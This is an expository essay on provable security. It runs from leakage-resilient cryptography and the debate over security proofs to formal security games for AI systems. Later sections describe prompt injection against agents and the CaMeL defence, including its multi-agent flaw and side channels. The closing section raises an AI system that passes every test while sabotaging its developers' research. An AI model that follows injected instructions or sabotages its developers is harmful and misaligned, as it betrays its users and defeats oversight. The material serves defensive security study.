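A limit on total leakage is hard to defend for a device that leaks a little with every use. One option is to make the key enormous, an approach called the bounded retrieval model, which Alwen, Dodis and Wichs discuss in *Survey*. If the key fills many gigabytes, an intruder may not be able to download enough of it unnoticed, provided that the scheme reads only a small part of the key each time it runs. Another option is to change the key regularly.

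### Refreshing the key

Kalai and Chen (2011), in *Cryptography Against Continual Memory Leakage*, classify these models by whether idle memory can leak and whether leakage can continue indefinitely. Two papers presented at the same conference in 2010 allowed both. They are Dodis, Haralambiev and colleagues, in *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks*, and Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket*. In both, the device periodically replaces its secret key with a new one that fits the same public key, so nobody else has to know about the change. For encryption, the game runs roughly as follows:

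1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the adversary the public key.
2. The adversary submits leakage functions and receives their outputs on the current secret key. The total length of these outputs may not exceed a fixed fraction of the key's length.
3. The challenger refreshes the secret key and erases the old one. The adversary may then return to step 2, as many times as it likes.
4. The adversary submits its two messages, and the game ends as in IND-CPA.

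The fraction of the key that may leak in each period depends on the hardness assumption. Dodis and colleagues built signatures, identification schemes and key exchange that tolerate leakage of about half the key if the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem (DDH) is hard in certain groups, or about a third under a weaker assumption. If a third of a 6,000-bit key leaks in every period, the adversary has 2 million bits after a thousand periods, over 300 times the length of the key. Brakerski and colleagues added public-key encryption, and their schemes tolerate leakage of nearly half the key under the same weaker assumption, or nearly all of it under a form of DDH.

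Earlier proofs relied on part of the key remaining unknown. That argument doesn't work when the total leakage has no limit, so Dodis and colleagues used a chain of games. In their basic construction, the public key contains an encryption of a random message m. A secret key consists of a second encryption of m, under a different scheme, and a zero-knowledge proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message. Refreshing the secret key gives its ciphertext and proof new randomness.

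Suppose that after many periods an adversary can produce a valid secret key of its own. Nobody can efficiently prove a false statement, so this key must contain an encryption of m. The argument replaces the device's key in the first period with a fake, which encrypts the number 1 and carries a simulated proof. The leaked bits are too few to expose the fake, so the adversary still produces an encryption of m. The argument then does the same for each later period in turn. In the last game, every key on the device is a fake, and the only encryption of m the adversary has seen is the one in the public key. It still produces a new encryption of m under the second scheme. The solver has the decryption key for that scheme, so it can read m and break the first scheme.

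These results assume that the device erases old keys completely. If a copy of the first key remained in memory, the adversary could extract it a little at a time. The refresh itself is also a weak point, since Brakerski and colleagues' schemes tolerate only a few bits of leakage there, proportional to the logarithm of the security parameter. Even that was difficult to prove. A single 10-bit leak can't help an adversary much, because it could guess the leak with probability 1/1,024. But it would guess the leaks from 100 refreshes correctly with probability only 2^-1000, so the proof needs a different argument.

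### What engineers can measure

Many engineers objected that none of these limits describes a real device. Faust's conference slides, *Unifying Leakage Models*, summarise their complaint about bounded leakage as "Beautiful theory!", followed by the remark that real leakages are "not quantitatively bounded". *Improved Reductions from Noisy to Bounded and Probing Leakages via Hockey-Stick Divergences*, by Obremski, Ribeiro, the side-channel specialist François-Xavier Standaert and others, makes the same point. A power recording can be far longer than the key it comes from, so a limit on length excludes it, even though noise in the recording protects the key.

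A laboratory can't confirm that a chip leaks "at most 100 bits" in this sense, because the limit covers every function someone might compute from the secret state, and an instrument measures only a few physical quantities. The laboratory can estimate the noise in those measurements, though, and cryptographers have developed models based on noise.

Noise also explains why masking works against power attacks. Suppose a device splits the same secret bit into fresh shares each time it runs, and an attacker can read each share correctly with probability 0.6. With two shares, the XOR of the readings is right if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The attacker has to repeat the measurement until the right answer stands out from the wrong one:

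| Shares | Chance that one trace gives the right bit | Traces needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 0.504 | 62,500 |
| 4 | 0.5008 | 1.6 million |

Each extra share multiplies the number of traces an attacker needs by 25. Chari and colleagues proved in 1999 that this number grows exponentially with the number of shares when the noise follows a bell curve. If the readings contained no noise, one trace would be enough however many shares the device used.

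Their analysis covered stored shares but not computation on them. Prouff and Rivain extended it to a complete masked cipher in 2013, but had to assume that the operation that refreshes the shares leaks nothing. Their proof also covered only attackers who don't know the messages or the ciphertexts.

### From noise to probes

*Unifying Leakage Models* (Duc, Dziembowski and Faust, 2014) removed these restrictions by connecting noisy readings to the 2003 probing model. It first replaces each noisy reading with a *random probe*, which reveals the exact value with some probability and otherwise reveals nothing. For example, an attacker who reads a bit correctly with probability 0.6 does no better than one who learns it for certain 20 percent of the time and guesses at random the rest of the time, since 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6. Any attack that works with the noisy readings therefore also works with the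 random probes.

The next step is to bound the number of wires the attacker learns. If each of 1,000 wires independently reveals its value with probability 0.1, the attacker learns about 100 values. The chance of learning 200 or more is less than one in 100 trillion. A circuit that is secure against an attacker with 200 probes is therefore secure against this attacker, except with that probability.

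This gives a theoretical basis for the common practice of proving a masked circuit secure against probes, even though real attackers measure power. But for a circuit of 10,000 gates that works on single bits, the theorem needs about 440 shares to bring the adversary's advantage below 2^-40. It also requires so much noise that an attacker reads each bit correctly with probability at most about 0.50004. Duc and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives no useful guarantee for devices with two, three or four shares. It also requires more noise when a circuit works on larger units. For the bytes used in AES, the loss in the first step grows from a factor of 2 to 256.

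Later researchers have tried to reduce these losses. In *Formal Security Proofs via Doeblin Coefficients* (2024), Béguinot, Cheng and colleagues looked for the best possible way to replace noisy readings with random probes. Obremski and colleagues found that the usual measures of noise were part of the problem. For example, one device might always reveal the first bit of its 128-bit key, while another reveals its whole 128-bit key once in 128 times and otherwise reveals nothing. Mutual information, a standard measure, is one bit for both devices, although the second is far more dangerous.

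Their measure uses two numbers, t and δ. Roughly, t is the number of bits that may leak routinely, and δ is the probability of a worse leak. They prove that an adversary with such a noisy signal could do almost as well with slightly more than t bits of ordinary bounded leakage. The difference is about five bits for an additional error of 2^-40. This result lets theorems about bounded leakage apply at noise levels several orders of magnitude lower than before. The improvement is smaller for masking, because the new measure can reduce the penalty for larger units but can't remove it.

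### Glitches

Masking proofs assume that each wire carries one value per clock cycle. In a real chip, signals arrive at slightly different times, so the output of a gate may flip several times before it settles. Engineers call these brief false values *glitches*. Suppose that z arrives late in the masked AND, so its wire still carries 0. For an instant the chip computes a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁, the value that the brackets were meant to avoid. Every flip draws power, so the measurement depends on both shares of a and both shares of b. The proof that the number of traces grows exponentially no longer applies, because it assumes that each share leaks separately.

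Researchers responded by strengthening the adversary's probes. In *glitch-extended probing*, a probe on a gate reveals every input that could influence the gate, going back to the last register, a storage cell that passes on its value only at the next clock tick. To meet this stricter definition, a designer can rearrange the masked AND. The chip computes z ⊕ a₁b₂ and z ⊕ a₂b₁ separately and stores both in registers, then in the next clock cycle combines the first with a₁b₁ and the second with a₂b₂. No single probe can then collect both shares of a or both shares of b. The change adds a clock cycle and two registers.

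### Assumptions a laboratory can test

Standaert, Olivier Pereira and Yu Yu responded to the measurement problem in 2013 with *simulatable leakage*. The designer provides a simulator that produces power traces without the key, and assumes that nobody can tell its traces from real ones. Laboratories can test this assumption by trying to tell them apart. The first simulator joined pieces of traces recorded with other keys. In 2014 Jake Longo and colleagues found a way to detect the joins and suggested other ways to build a simulator. Researchers therefore showed within a year that the assumption was wrong for the first simulator, which they couldn't have done for a limit on arbitrary leakage.

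Designers can also avoid relying on one model for the whole device. Power attacks usually need many traces made with the same key. Obremski and colleagues describe *leakage-resistant modes*, which use the long-term key only to produce a temporary key that they replace frequently. The first step needs strong masking because an attacker can observe it repeatedly. The remaining steps can run with light protection or none because they use each temporary key only a few times.

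Masking only the first use of the block cipher saves a lot of computation. Suppose a masked use takes 16 times as much computation as an ordinary one, and a message needs 1,000 uses. Masking them all takes as much computation as 16,000 ordinary uses, while masking only the first takes as much as 1,015, plus the work of replacing the keys.

Designers still need to know that a few traces of the unmasked steps reveal little. Obremski and colleagues' calculations suggest that AES hardware that processes many bits in parallel can meet their noise requirement without masking. Laboratories would have to check this for each design because, as *Leakage Resilient Cryptography* (Standaert, 2011) points out, every device leaks, but the leakage differs from one device to another.

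## What a correct proof tells the people who rely on it

People who choose a cryptographic product seldom read its security proof and usually learn only that one exists. Cryptographers have argued publicly about how much confidence that should give since 2004, when Koblitz and Menezes wrote in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* that the theorem-proof style of mathematics has limited relevance to cryptography and often leads to confusing and misleading papers. Goldreich replied that the paper's claims were "utterly wrong" before the Journal of Cryptology published it in 2007 with an editor's note. Not every theorist agreed with him. The blog post *breaking provably secure systems* (2010) credits Koblitz with "some serious points", though its author hopes not to lose a "theory membership card" for saying so.

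### The word "proof"

Koblitz and Menezes object to the word "proof" for two reasons. It suggests complete certainty, because most people accept a proved theorem from someone else's field without question. It also intimidates non-specialists, who don't expect to read a proof, let alone challenge it. An engineer who hears that a protocol is proven secure may see no reason to study it further. Koblitz and Menezes prefer the word "argument", since any educated person can try to follow and question an argument.

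They still value the proofs. They quote Jonathan Katz's remark that dismissing proofs for falling short of the standards of pure mathematics would be "snobbery at its purest". They think that writing a proof forces authors to be precise, and that a finished proof rules out whole categories of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. When a reduction won't work, the obstacle may point to a real weakness that the designer can fix.

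Their opponents don't like the term "provable security" either. Goldreich says "provable" adds nothing to "secure", since scientists shouldn't claim a property they can't establish. Damgård, in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, prefers "security reduction", because the proof only relates the scheme to a problem that nobody has shown to be hard. The two sides disagree mainly about how far proofs should guide design.

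### Proofs for practitioners

Bellare and Rogaway approached this question as designers who wanted people to use their schemes. Bellare (1999) complained in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* that the theory had had almost no effect on deployed protocols. Theorists built slow schemes from functions such as RSA and stated their results in terms of polynomials, while engineers used block ciphers and needed numerical results. He and Rogaway kept the definitions and reductions but applied them to block ciphers and worked out explicit bounds.

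One of their examples is CBC-MAC, which runs a message through cipher-block chaining and uses the last block as the tag. Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway showed that an adversary who has seen tags on q messages, each n blocks long, can forge a new one with probability at most

> ε + (3q²n² + 1)/2^l,

where l is the block length in bits and ε is the adversary's chance of telling the cipher from a random function. DES has 64-bit blocks, so after a million tags on 16-block messages the second term is about 1 in 24,000. Preneel and van Oorschot found an attack that works after about 2^(l/2) messages, or four billion for DES. For two-block messages, the bound stays below 1 until about 1.2 billion, so the proof and the attack differ by less than a factor of four. Bellare recommends looking for the best attack even when there is a proof, because together they show how secure the scheme is.

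Defenders of proofs disagree about random oracles. Bellare, who helped introduce them, argues that a proof in the random oracle model at least rules out attacks that treat the hash function as random, which is how many attackers treat it. Goldreich wants to abolish the model because people mistake a useful sanity check for evidence of security. He compares the model to the bronze serpent that Moses made to cure snakebites, which King Hezekiah later smashed because people had begun to worship it. Koblitz and Menezes are closer to Bellare's view of the model than Goldreich is.

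### The critics' case

The case against relying on proofs has four steps:

1. A security theorem covers only the attacks that its model allows, and only if its assumptions hold.
2. Real attackers don't have to stay within the model.
3. People who hear that a product is proven secure expect it to withstand all attacks.
4. They therefore trust it too much and examine it too little.

Nobody in the dispute denies that a theorem covers only its model. Bellare's own list of what a proof leaves out includes timing attacks, buggy software, lost passwords and insiders. Attackers do go outside the model. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* describes an attack on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, which already had a security proof. The attackers sent small pieces of ciphertext and learned a little each time from how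 the recipient reacted. The proof's model did not include differences in how real software reports errors.

There is less evidence about how people react to proofs. Some experts have claimed too much for them. In the late 1990s Shoup, who later found the gap in the OAEP proof, wrote that a proof leaves only "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem. Period." But Koblitz and Menezes offer no measurements to show that users examine proven products less carefully. The history of OCB2 supports both sides. It remained an international standard for nine years with a fatal flaw, as the critics might expect, but Inoue and Minematsu found the flaw by rereading its proof.

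Exaggerated claims can also reduce trust in proofs. Degabriele, Paterson and Watson, two of whom found the SSH attack, warn that practitioners who take a proof as an absolute statement may lose confidence in all such proofs when a scheme fails.

### The defenders' case

Goldreich's argument also has four steps:

1. The adversary acts after the designer has finished, and looks for something the designer didn't expect.
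2. The designer's intuition therefore can't show that a scheme is safe, because the intuition that counts is the adversary's.
3. A rigorous proof covers every attack within the definition, including those that nobody has thought of.
4. When a proof and intuition disagree, the designer should follow the proof.

OAEP gives some support to the claim about unforeseen attacks. Bellare points out that Bleichenbacher's attack on the older RSA format doesn't work on OAEP, although he and Rogaway hadn't thought of that attack when they designed the scheme. The example is weaker than it seemed in 1999, because their proof turned out not to cover adaptive attacks.

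The main difficulty is that the designer also writes the definition before the adversary acts. A designer who can't foresee every attack can't be sure that the definition covers every power an attacker might have.

It can also be a mistake to drop a precaution because a proof seems to make it unnecessary, as Krawczyk did when he left MQV's test of public keys out of HMQV. Goldreich answers that errors are a reason to apply rigorous analysis more carefully, not to abandon it. That is fair, but a designer has to decide whether to keep the test before anyone has found the error in the proof.

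Designers also need a rule for cases with no proof to follow. Damgård describes an adversary that records encrypted traffic between many computers, each with its own key pair. It then breaks into some of them one by one, choosing each target based on what it has read so far. Writing in 2007, Damgård knew of no proof for ordinary public-key encryption that the adversary learns only the messages sent to the computers it breaks into, although this seems obvious.

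The usual proof shows that a simulator could produce everything the adversary sees when given only the messages on the computers the adversary has broken into. The simulator has to supply all the ciphertexts at the start. When the adversary breaks into a computer, the simulator is given the real message, but the ciphertext it already supplied decrypts to something else. *Non-committing encryption* solves this by letting the simulator create ciphertexts that it can later match to any message. But it is much slower, and the known versions need interaction and new keys for every message.

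Most practitioners trust their intuition and use ordinary encryption. Damgård finds nothing wrong with this as long as they understand the extra risk, and he asks theorists to help estimate that risk. For an engineer with a deadline, this advice is more useful than a rule that applies only when a proof is available.

### Do the failures count against the method?

Koblitz and Menezes cite many schemes that were proven secure and later broken. Goldreich replies that people blame proofs for the faults of definitions. A scheme can be useless despite a correct security proof if the proof relies on an inadequate definition of security.

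This defence fits CKKS, which met IND-CPA but revealed its key to anyone who saw decrypted results. But the defence is incomplete. Goldreich himself treats writing the definition as the first stage of the method, so if definitions often prove inadequate, that is a weakness of the method. And if every failure counts only against a particular definition, assumption or author, no failure could count against the method.

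A better defence is that the failures lead to improvements. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. The definition Li and Micciancio wrote after breaking CKKS fits this pattern. This example shows that the field learns from its mistakes, but not that proven schemes protect users better than unproven ones.

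Neither side compared how often proven and unproven schemes fail. Goldreich asserts in a footnote that schemes based on intuition have failed "way more often", but gives no figures. Koblitz and Menezes list failures of proven schemes without counting the proven schemes that survived or the unproven ones that failed.

A fair comparison of schemes with and without proofs would start with a fixed group, such as all the entries in a public competition. Before anyone attacked the schemes, researchers would record which ones had proofs and what those proofs covered. They would follow every scheme for the same number of years and allow for how hard people had tried to break each one. They would also need to separate the effect of a proof from the skill of the designers. Such a study would be difficult now because so few designers publish a scheme without a proof.

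### Why security can't be observed

One forged signature shows that a signature scheme is insecure, but no number of failed attacks can show that it is secure. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) calls this an inherent asymmetry in computer security.

Krawczyk argues for relying on formal models because no experiment can show that attacks are infeasible. Herley and van Oorschot agree about experiments but reply that a proof can't show this for a real system either. A proof establishes a property of a mathematical system, and only observation can show how closely a real system resembles it.

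The asymmetry also makes it hard to show that a precaution is useless. To refute the rule that a secure password needs at least eight characters, including digits and symbols, someone would have to produce a secure password that breaks it, but nobody can establish by observation that a password is secure. Herley and van Oorschot suggest this is one reason security advice accumulates.

The same problem arises when a designer adds an ingredient to a scheme only to make the reduction work. Koblitz and Menezes warn that such additions can create new weaknesses, especially by making the protocol more complicated. Damgård replies that the ingredient might be what prevents a devastating attack nobody has noticed. Years without an attack on a simpler version wouldn't settle whether the scheme needs the ingredient, but a new proof can help, as it did with the extra hash input in Schnorr signatures.

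Even so, a proof makes a security claim easier to test. It lets people check separate, narrower claims instead of only looking for attacks on the whole system. For example, they can check whether the software rejects invalid points, whether its running time is independent of the key, or whether anyone can factor a certain number. If one of these claims turns out to be false, they know what to repair.

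### A smaller and older target

Bellare describes cryptographers as turning "atomic primitives", such as RSA or a block cipher, into protocols. There are few good primitives, and specialists study them for decades. Protocols are far more numerous, and many fail even though the primitive inside them is sound. A reduction lets analysts concentrate on the primitive.

Damgård argues that even a loose reduction helps rule out attacks caused by design errors. Bleichenbacher's attack got around the RSA problem without solving it. If the old format had had a reduction from the RSA problem, even a loose one, the attack would have given an efficient way to solve that problem, so the reduction would have ruled the attack out. In Damgård's experience, design errors usually lead to attacks like this one, which get around the underlying problem.

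An asymptotic reduction covers only polynomial-time attacks. MQDSS, a signature scheme based on systems of quadratic equations, has such a reduction. Its designers aimed for 128 bits of security and chose key sizes based on the fastest known ways of solving the equations. In 2019 Kales and Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in about 2^95 operations. Their attack takes exponential time, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, but it needs about eight billion times fewer operations than the 128-bit target.

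Koblitz and Menezes cite Brian Snow's observation that a proof also helps attackers by showing them which attacks aren't worth trying.

### What a careful user may conclude

Wikström has a practical interest in how people interpret proofs, because election authorities in Israel, Spain, Norway and Estonia have used his software for mixing encrypted votes. He writes out the usual reasoning from a theorem to trust in a system and finds that it omits the premise that other people must also believe the hardness assumption. Bellare gives advice on checking a claim of provable security.

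Their advice and the failures described above suggest the following conditions. If any of them fails, the user loses the guarantee, although the scheme may still be secure. If they all hold, the user can expect the scheme to withstand every attack of the defined kind, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, for as long as the estimates of computing power and the hardness assumption remain sound.

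1. The product runs the scheme that the theorem describes, including every check on incoming data.
2. The definition covers the harm that the user wants to prevent. For example, a proof of IND-CPA security isn't enough if attackers can get other ciphertexts decrypted.
3. Attackers can't observe or do anything that the game leaves out, such as measuring response times.
4. Independent experts have checked the proof. A user with some training can at least look for the algorithm that turns an adversary into a problem solver, since a reduction without one is incomplete.
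5. Many people have tried and failed to refute the hardness assumption, and the user has counted any random oracle or generic group as a further assumption.
6. The numerical bound still gives enough security after the user has entered the actual key length, number of users and amount of data.
7. The people who run the system generate keys at random, keep them secret and install software that works correctly.
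8. If the scheme has to convince third parties, as a signature on a contract does, they accept the hardness assumption too.

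## Security games for AI systems attacked from outside

In some attacks on AI systems, as in the earlier games, an outsider attacks and a developer defends. The outsider might be a user who wants a forbidden answer, or a stranger who writes a web page that the system will read. In March 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich, Microsoft Research, Georgetown University and the University of Washington published a security game for this case. They call the system under attack an *AIOracle*. The term covers chatbots, image classifiers and *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools such as an email program.

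### The AIOracle game

An AIOracle has two phases. In the LEARN phase, the developer trains a model in one or more rounds, each with its own data. In the INFER phase, the finished model receives a *prompt* (the user's request) and a *context* (everything else it reads, such as the developer's instructions and any documents), then returns a result.

A rule called φ determines whether the result is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless, for that prompt and context. If a user asks which meeting is next, "the one after your current meeting" is correct but useless, so φ should reject it.

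The adversary always chooses the prompt. Four flags grant it further access:

| Flag | What the adversary may do |
|---|---|
| inject_learn | Change the training data in a given round |
| see_model | Inspect the model after a given round |
| black_box | Query the finished model before choosing the prompt |
| inject_infer | Choose the context as well as the prompt |

For example, an attacker has see_model when the developer has published the model in full. Someone who plants text on a web page controls only part of the context, so the game gives them more power than they have.

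The adversary wins if φ rejects the result. A second rule, ψ, excludes trivial wins. For example, an adversary that controls all the training data could teach the model that elephants fly and then ask whether they do. ψ serves the same purpose as the ban on decrypting the challenge ciphertext. The researchers specify what ψ should depend on but not exactly which wins it excludes.

Unlike a good encryption scheme, an AI system often fails when nobody is attacking it. The researchers therefore define *completeness*, p, as a lower limit on the probability of an acceptable result without an attack. The adversary's advantage is

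> Pr[adversary wins] − (1 − p).

If p is 0.98, the system may fail 2 percent of the time anyway. If it fails 10 percent of the time under attack, the advantage is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08.

The adversary's advantage means little without p. A second system with a completeness of 0.90 that fails 10 percent of the time under attack gives the adversary no advantage, but its users see as many bad results as users of the first system. Because p is only a lower limit, the developer of the first system could also claim 0.90 instead of 0.98 and report an advantage of zero.

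Completeness is also hard to establish, because the definition covers prompts and contexts from every efficient algorithm that hasn't seen the model, including one that always outputs the same troublesome prompt. If that prompt makes the system fail half the time, p is at most 0.5. An attacker who uses it then has no advantage, so the failure counts as an ordinary defect in the game. Measuring 98 percent success on typical requests therefore doesn't show that p is 0.98.

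Cryptographic standards can also conflict with the purpose of training. In one security game, the adversary must tell which of two examples was in the training data. Suppose the adversary's advantage is at most ε when a classifier is trained on n labelled pictures of cats and dogs. A hybrid argument switches the labels one picture at a time. Each switch can change the classifier's behaviour only slightly, yet after n switches it should call every cat a dog. If the training method treats the two labels alike, its completeness, the probability that the classifier is right, is at most 1/2 + nε. With 10,000 pictures and an ε of 2^-60, the classifier does almost no better than a coin toss. To be right 98 percent of the time, it needs an ε of at least 0.000048, which is not negligible by cryptographic standards.

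### A generator and a checker

The requirements in φ can be divided between two systems. A generator proposes a helpful result, and a checker decides whether it is harmless. If the checker rejects the result, the user gets a blank reply. The combination is provably complete and secure if both parts are.

The proof turns an adversary against the combination into an adversary against one part by simulating the other part. If the combination fails only when at least one part fails, its failure rate is at most the sum of the parts' failure rates. Suppose each part has a completeness of 0.99, and no adversary has an advantage above 0.03 against either. Each part then has a failure rate of at most 0.04 under attack, so the combination's is at most 0.08. The combination's completeness is at least 0.98, so an adversary's advantage against it is at most 0.06.

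The proof omits the case where the generator proposes something helpful but harmful and the checker correctly rejects it. Neither part has failed at its job, but the user gets nothing. The theorem therefore holds only if φ accepts a blank reply in that case. φ can't accept blank replies to every request, because a system that never answered would then count as perfect.

The theorem also rests on a much weaker foundation than the ElGamal proof, which relies on the hardness of DDH, a problem that anyone can study without knowing about ElGamal. The theorem assumes that two AI systems are secure, without reducing their security to a hard problem. The researchers also say that φ can't be implemented, because no algorithm can define what is correct or useful in general. The reduction still works, since it only has to run the adversary and the two systems. But no program can decide who wins the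 game, so the assumption isn't falsifiable even in the broad sense that cryptographers use. People can judge individual results, though they may disagree.

The developer also can't count on a small, simple checker. Goldwasser and colleagues have proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that filters with much less computing power than the model they guard can't reliably block harmful output. The AIOracle researchers suggest that the generator help by writing code with enough structure and documentation for the checker to verify it, but a developer can't rely on this help if the AI system itself may be the adversary.

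### Certified robustness to small changes

Developers can avoid φ by promising less. *Certified robustness* guarantees only that a classifier's answer stays the same when an attacker makes a small change to the input. Researchers became interested in this guarantee after finding in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice could make image classifiers give wrong answers.

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a precise guarantee for *randomised smoothing*, a method that adds random noise to each of many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose the colour values in the image run from 0 to 1, the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 84 percent of the noisy copies are classified as "panda". The size of a change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its colour values.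 A change of size 0.25 can reduce the 84 percent majority to 69 percent at worst, and a change of size 0.5 can reduce it to 50 percent, so the answer stays "panda" for every change smaller than 0.5.

This adversary model is exact. The attacker may use any method and unlimited computing power, and the proof needs no hardness assumption. The remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the 84 percent from a limited number of copies, and using more copies reduces that uncertainty.

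But the limit on the attacker is artificial, because real attackers have no reason to stay within it. A standard colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly, alters each value by about a third of a brightness level on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is usually a much larger change by this measure, though few people would notice it.

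Researchers have made substantial progress within the limit. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, Cohen and his colleagues could certify correct answers for 49 percent of images against changes smaller than 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 percent by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classifying. Other researchers have adapted certificates to text, for example by limiting how many words an attacker may add. The number of added words is a poor measure of how much a request has changed, since adding "not" can reverse its meaning.

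### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

Agents need a different kind of guarantee, because they read emails and web pages that strangers have written. In *prompt injection*, an agent follows instructions hidden in such text, which it was only supposed to read. CaMeL, a defence that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't rely on a model to recognise these instructions. It uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

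1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program for the task.
2. The interpreter runs this program and makes all the calls to tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, a second model reads the document. This model can't use tools, and the planning model never sees its answer.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the developer's policies before each tool call.

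Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The planning model fixes these steps before any model opens the notes. Text in the notes may distort the summary, but it can't add a step that deletes a file. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property *control-flow integrity*. Untrusted data may affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't create a new branch.

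In CaMeL's adversary model, the user's request and some of the tools are trusted, but an attacker may control the other data. A computer can check whether an action was in the plan, so the guarantee doesn't depend on φ. The guarantee also doesn't ensure acceptable behaviour, because CaMeL may work exactly as intended even when the user asks for something harmful or the summary is wrong.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on groups of agents that delegate tasks to one another. They adapted a standard benchmark, AgentDojo, and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, and 0.2 percent succeeded when each agent used it separately. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than general immunity.

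The remaining 0.2 percent came from a weakness in how the agents worked together. CaMeL trusts the user's request, but when one agent delegates to another, the second treats the first's message as the user's request, even though that message may contain untrusted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, control-flow integrity fails for every hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source, even if it holds for each agent alone. Their repaired version, multi-CaMeL, sends the data through a separate channel that the second planning model can't read. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4 percent for each model on attacks of this kind.

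CaMeL also makes agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with its policies on tool calls switched off, and found that it lowered the success rate on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Switching the policies on halves CaMeL's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026).

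The loss can be greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because the planning model must plan for screens it can't see. In Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues' *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), such plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. Policies are also hard to write for these agents, since the same click may open a menu or delete a file depending on the screen.

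### CaMeL's side channels

CaMeL controls where data may go, but an agent's behaviour can still reveal something about the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists timing, the number of times a loop runs and error handling as side channels that CaMeL doesn't inherently block. CaMeL's designers had already analysed several such leaks. *PolicySniff* (2026) reports that they added a strict mode that also tracks how private data affects the choice of later steps. Strict mode addresses their examples involving errors and requests to outside services. Their timing example needs a clock, which the interpreter doesn't provide.

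Garby and colleagues found two further gaps in CaMeL. It doesn't track what someone can learn from the program skipping a step. Also, each time a policy blocks a run, the refusal may reveal one bit about private data, and the software around the interpreter allows repeated attempts. No theorem rules out such gaps, and CaMeL's designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work.

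Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents and proved that it has a property called *noninterference*. Roughly, if two runs differ only in their secret inputs, an observer without access to secrets sees the same outputs with the same probabilities. Like IND-CPA, this definition depends on whether an observer can distinguish two cases, so no one has to judge which facts are sensitive. The theorem doesn't rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. A proof assistant has checked it for the interpreter that actually runs the agent. On the banking tasks, their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and was about as useful as CaMeL running without its policies.

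### The missing definition of acceptable behaviour

In the 2025 slides *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan asks what access an adversary has, what its goals are and what measures its success. The AIOracle flags specify the access, but the goals and the measure of success depend on φ, which nobody has written down. After listing attacks on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, Vaikuntanathan writes that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment".

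Goldwasser raises a similar doubt in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), where she says she doesn't know what "aligning with human values" means because those values "seem to be a moving target". According to the MIT course she teaches with Vaikuntanathan, a definition of "doing what humans want" must remain stable under optimisation and keep working as systems become more capable. Stability under optimisation means that a system trained to satisfy the definition shouldn't be able to do so while defeating its purpose.

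Goldwasser and Micali could define secure encryption without deciding which facts about a message were sensitive, because a ciphertext can hide all of them except the length and still be useful to the recipient. An AI developer can't block every answer, because the system would then be useless, so someone has to decide which answers are acceptable.

Without that decision, researchers can't measure attacks reliably either. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Javier Rando and colleagues contrast attacks on language models with older work on image classifiers, where an attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's answer while keeping the change to the image within a numerical limit. Attacks on language models have no such natural limit, and whether an output is harmful is often a matter of judgement. Progress was slow even on the well-defined image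 problem, and they warn that another decade of research may bring little more progress.

NIST recommends that organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems instead of securing them once, because a recent proof shows that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive attacker. This may be the best available advice, but it returns developers to the cycle of attacks and patches that cryptographers tried to escape in the 1980s by defining security first.

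## What an adversary model needs when the AI system is the adversary

The AIOracle game and CaMeL put the developer and the AI system on the same side, with the attacker outside. But training might produce a system that works against its developers, for example by doing well on every test and then sabotaging the research they give it. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, take no position on that and ask how developers could argue that a particular system won't work against them.

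A security proof that treats the AI system as the adversary would need the same parts as a proof about encryption, but the developer starts from a weaker position. Alice and Bob share a key that Eve lacks, and they don't need to deal with Eve. The developer has no such key and wants to use the AI system's work.

### Winning, abilities and interface

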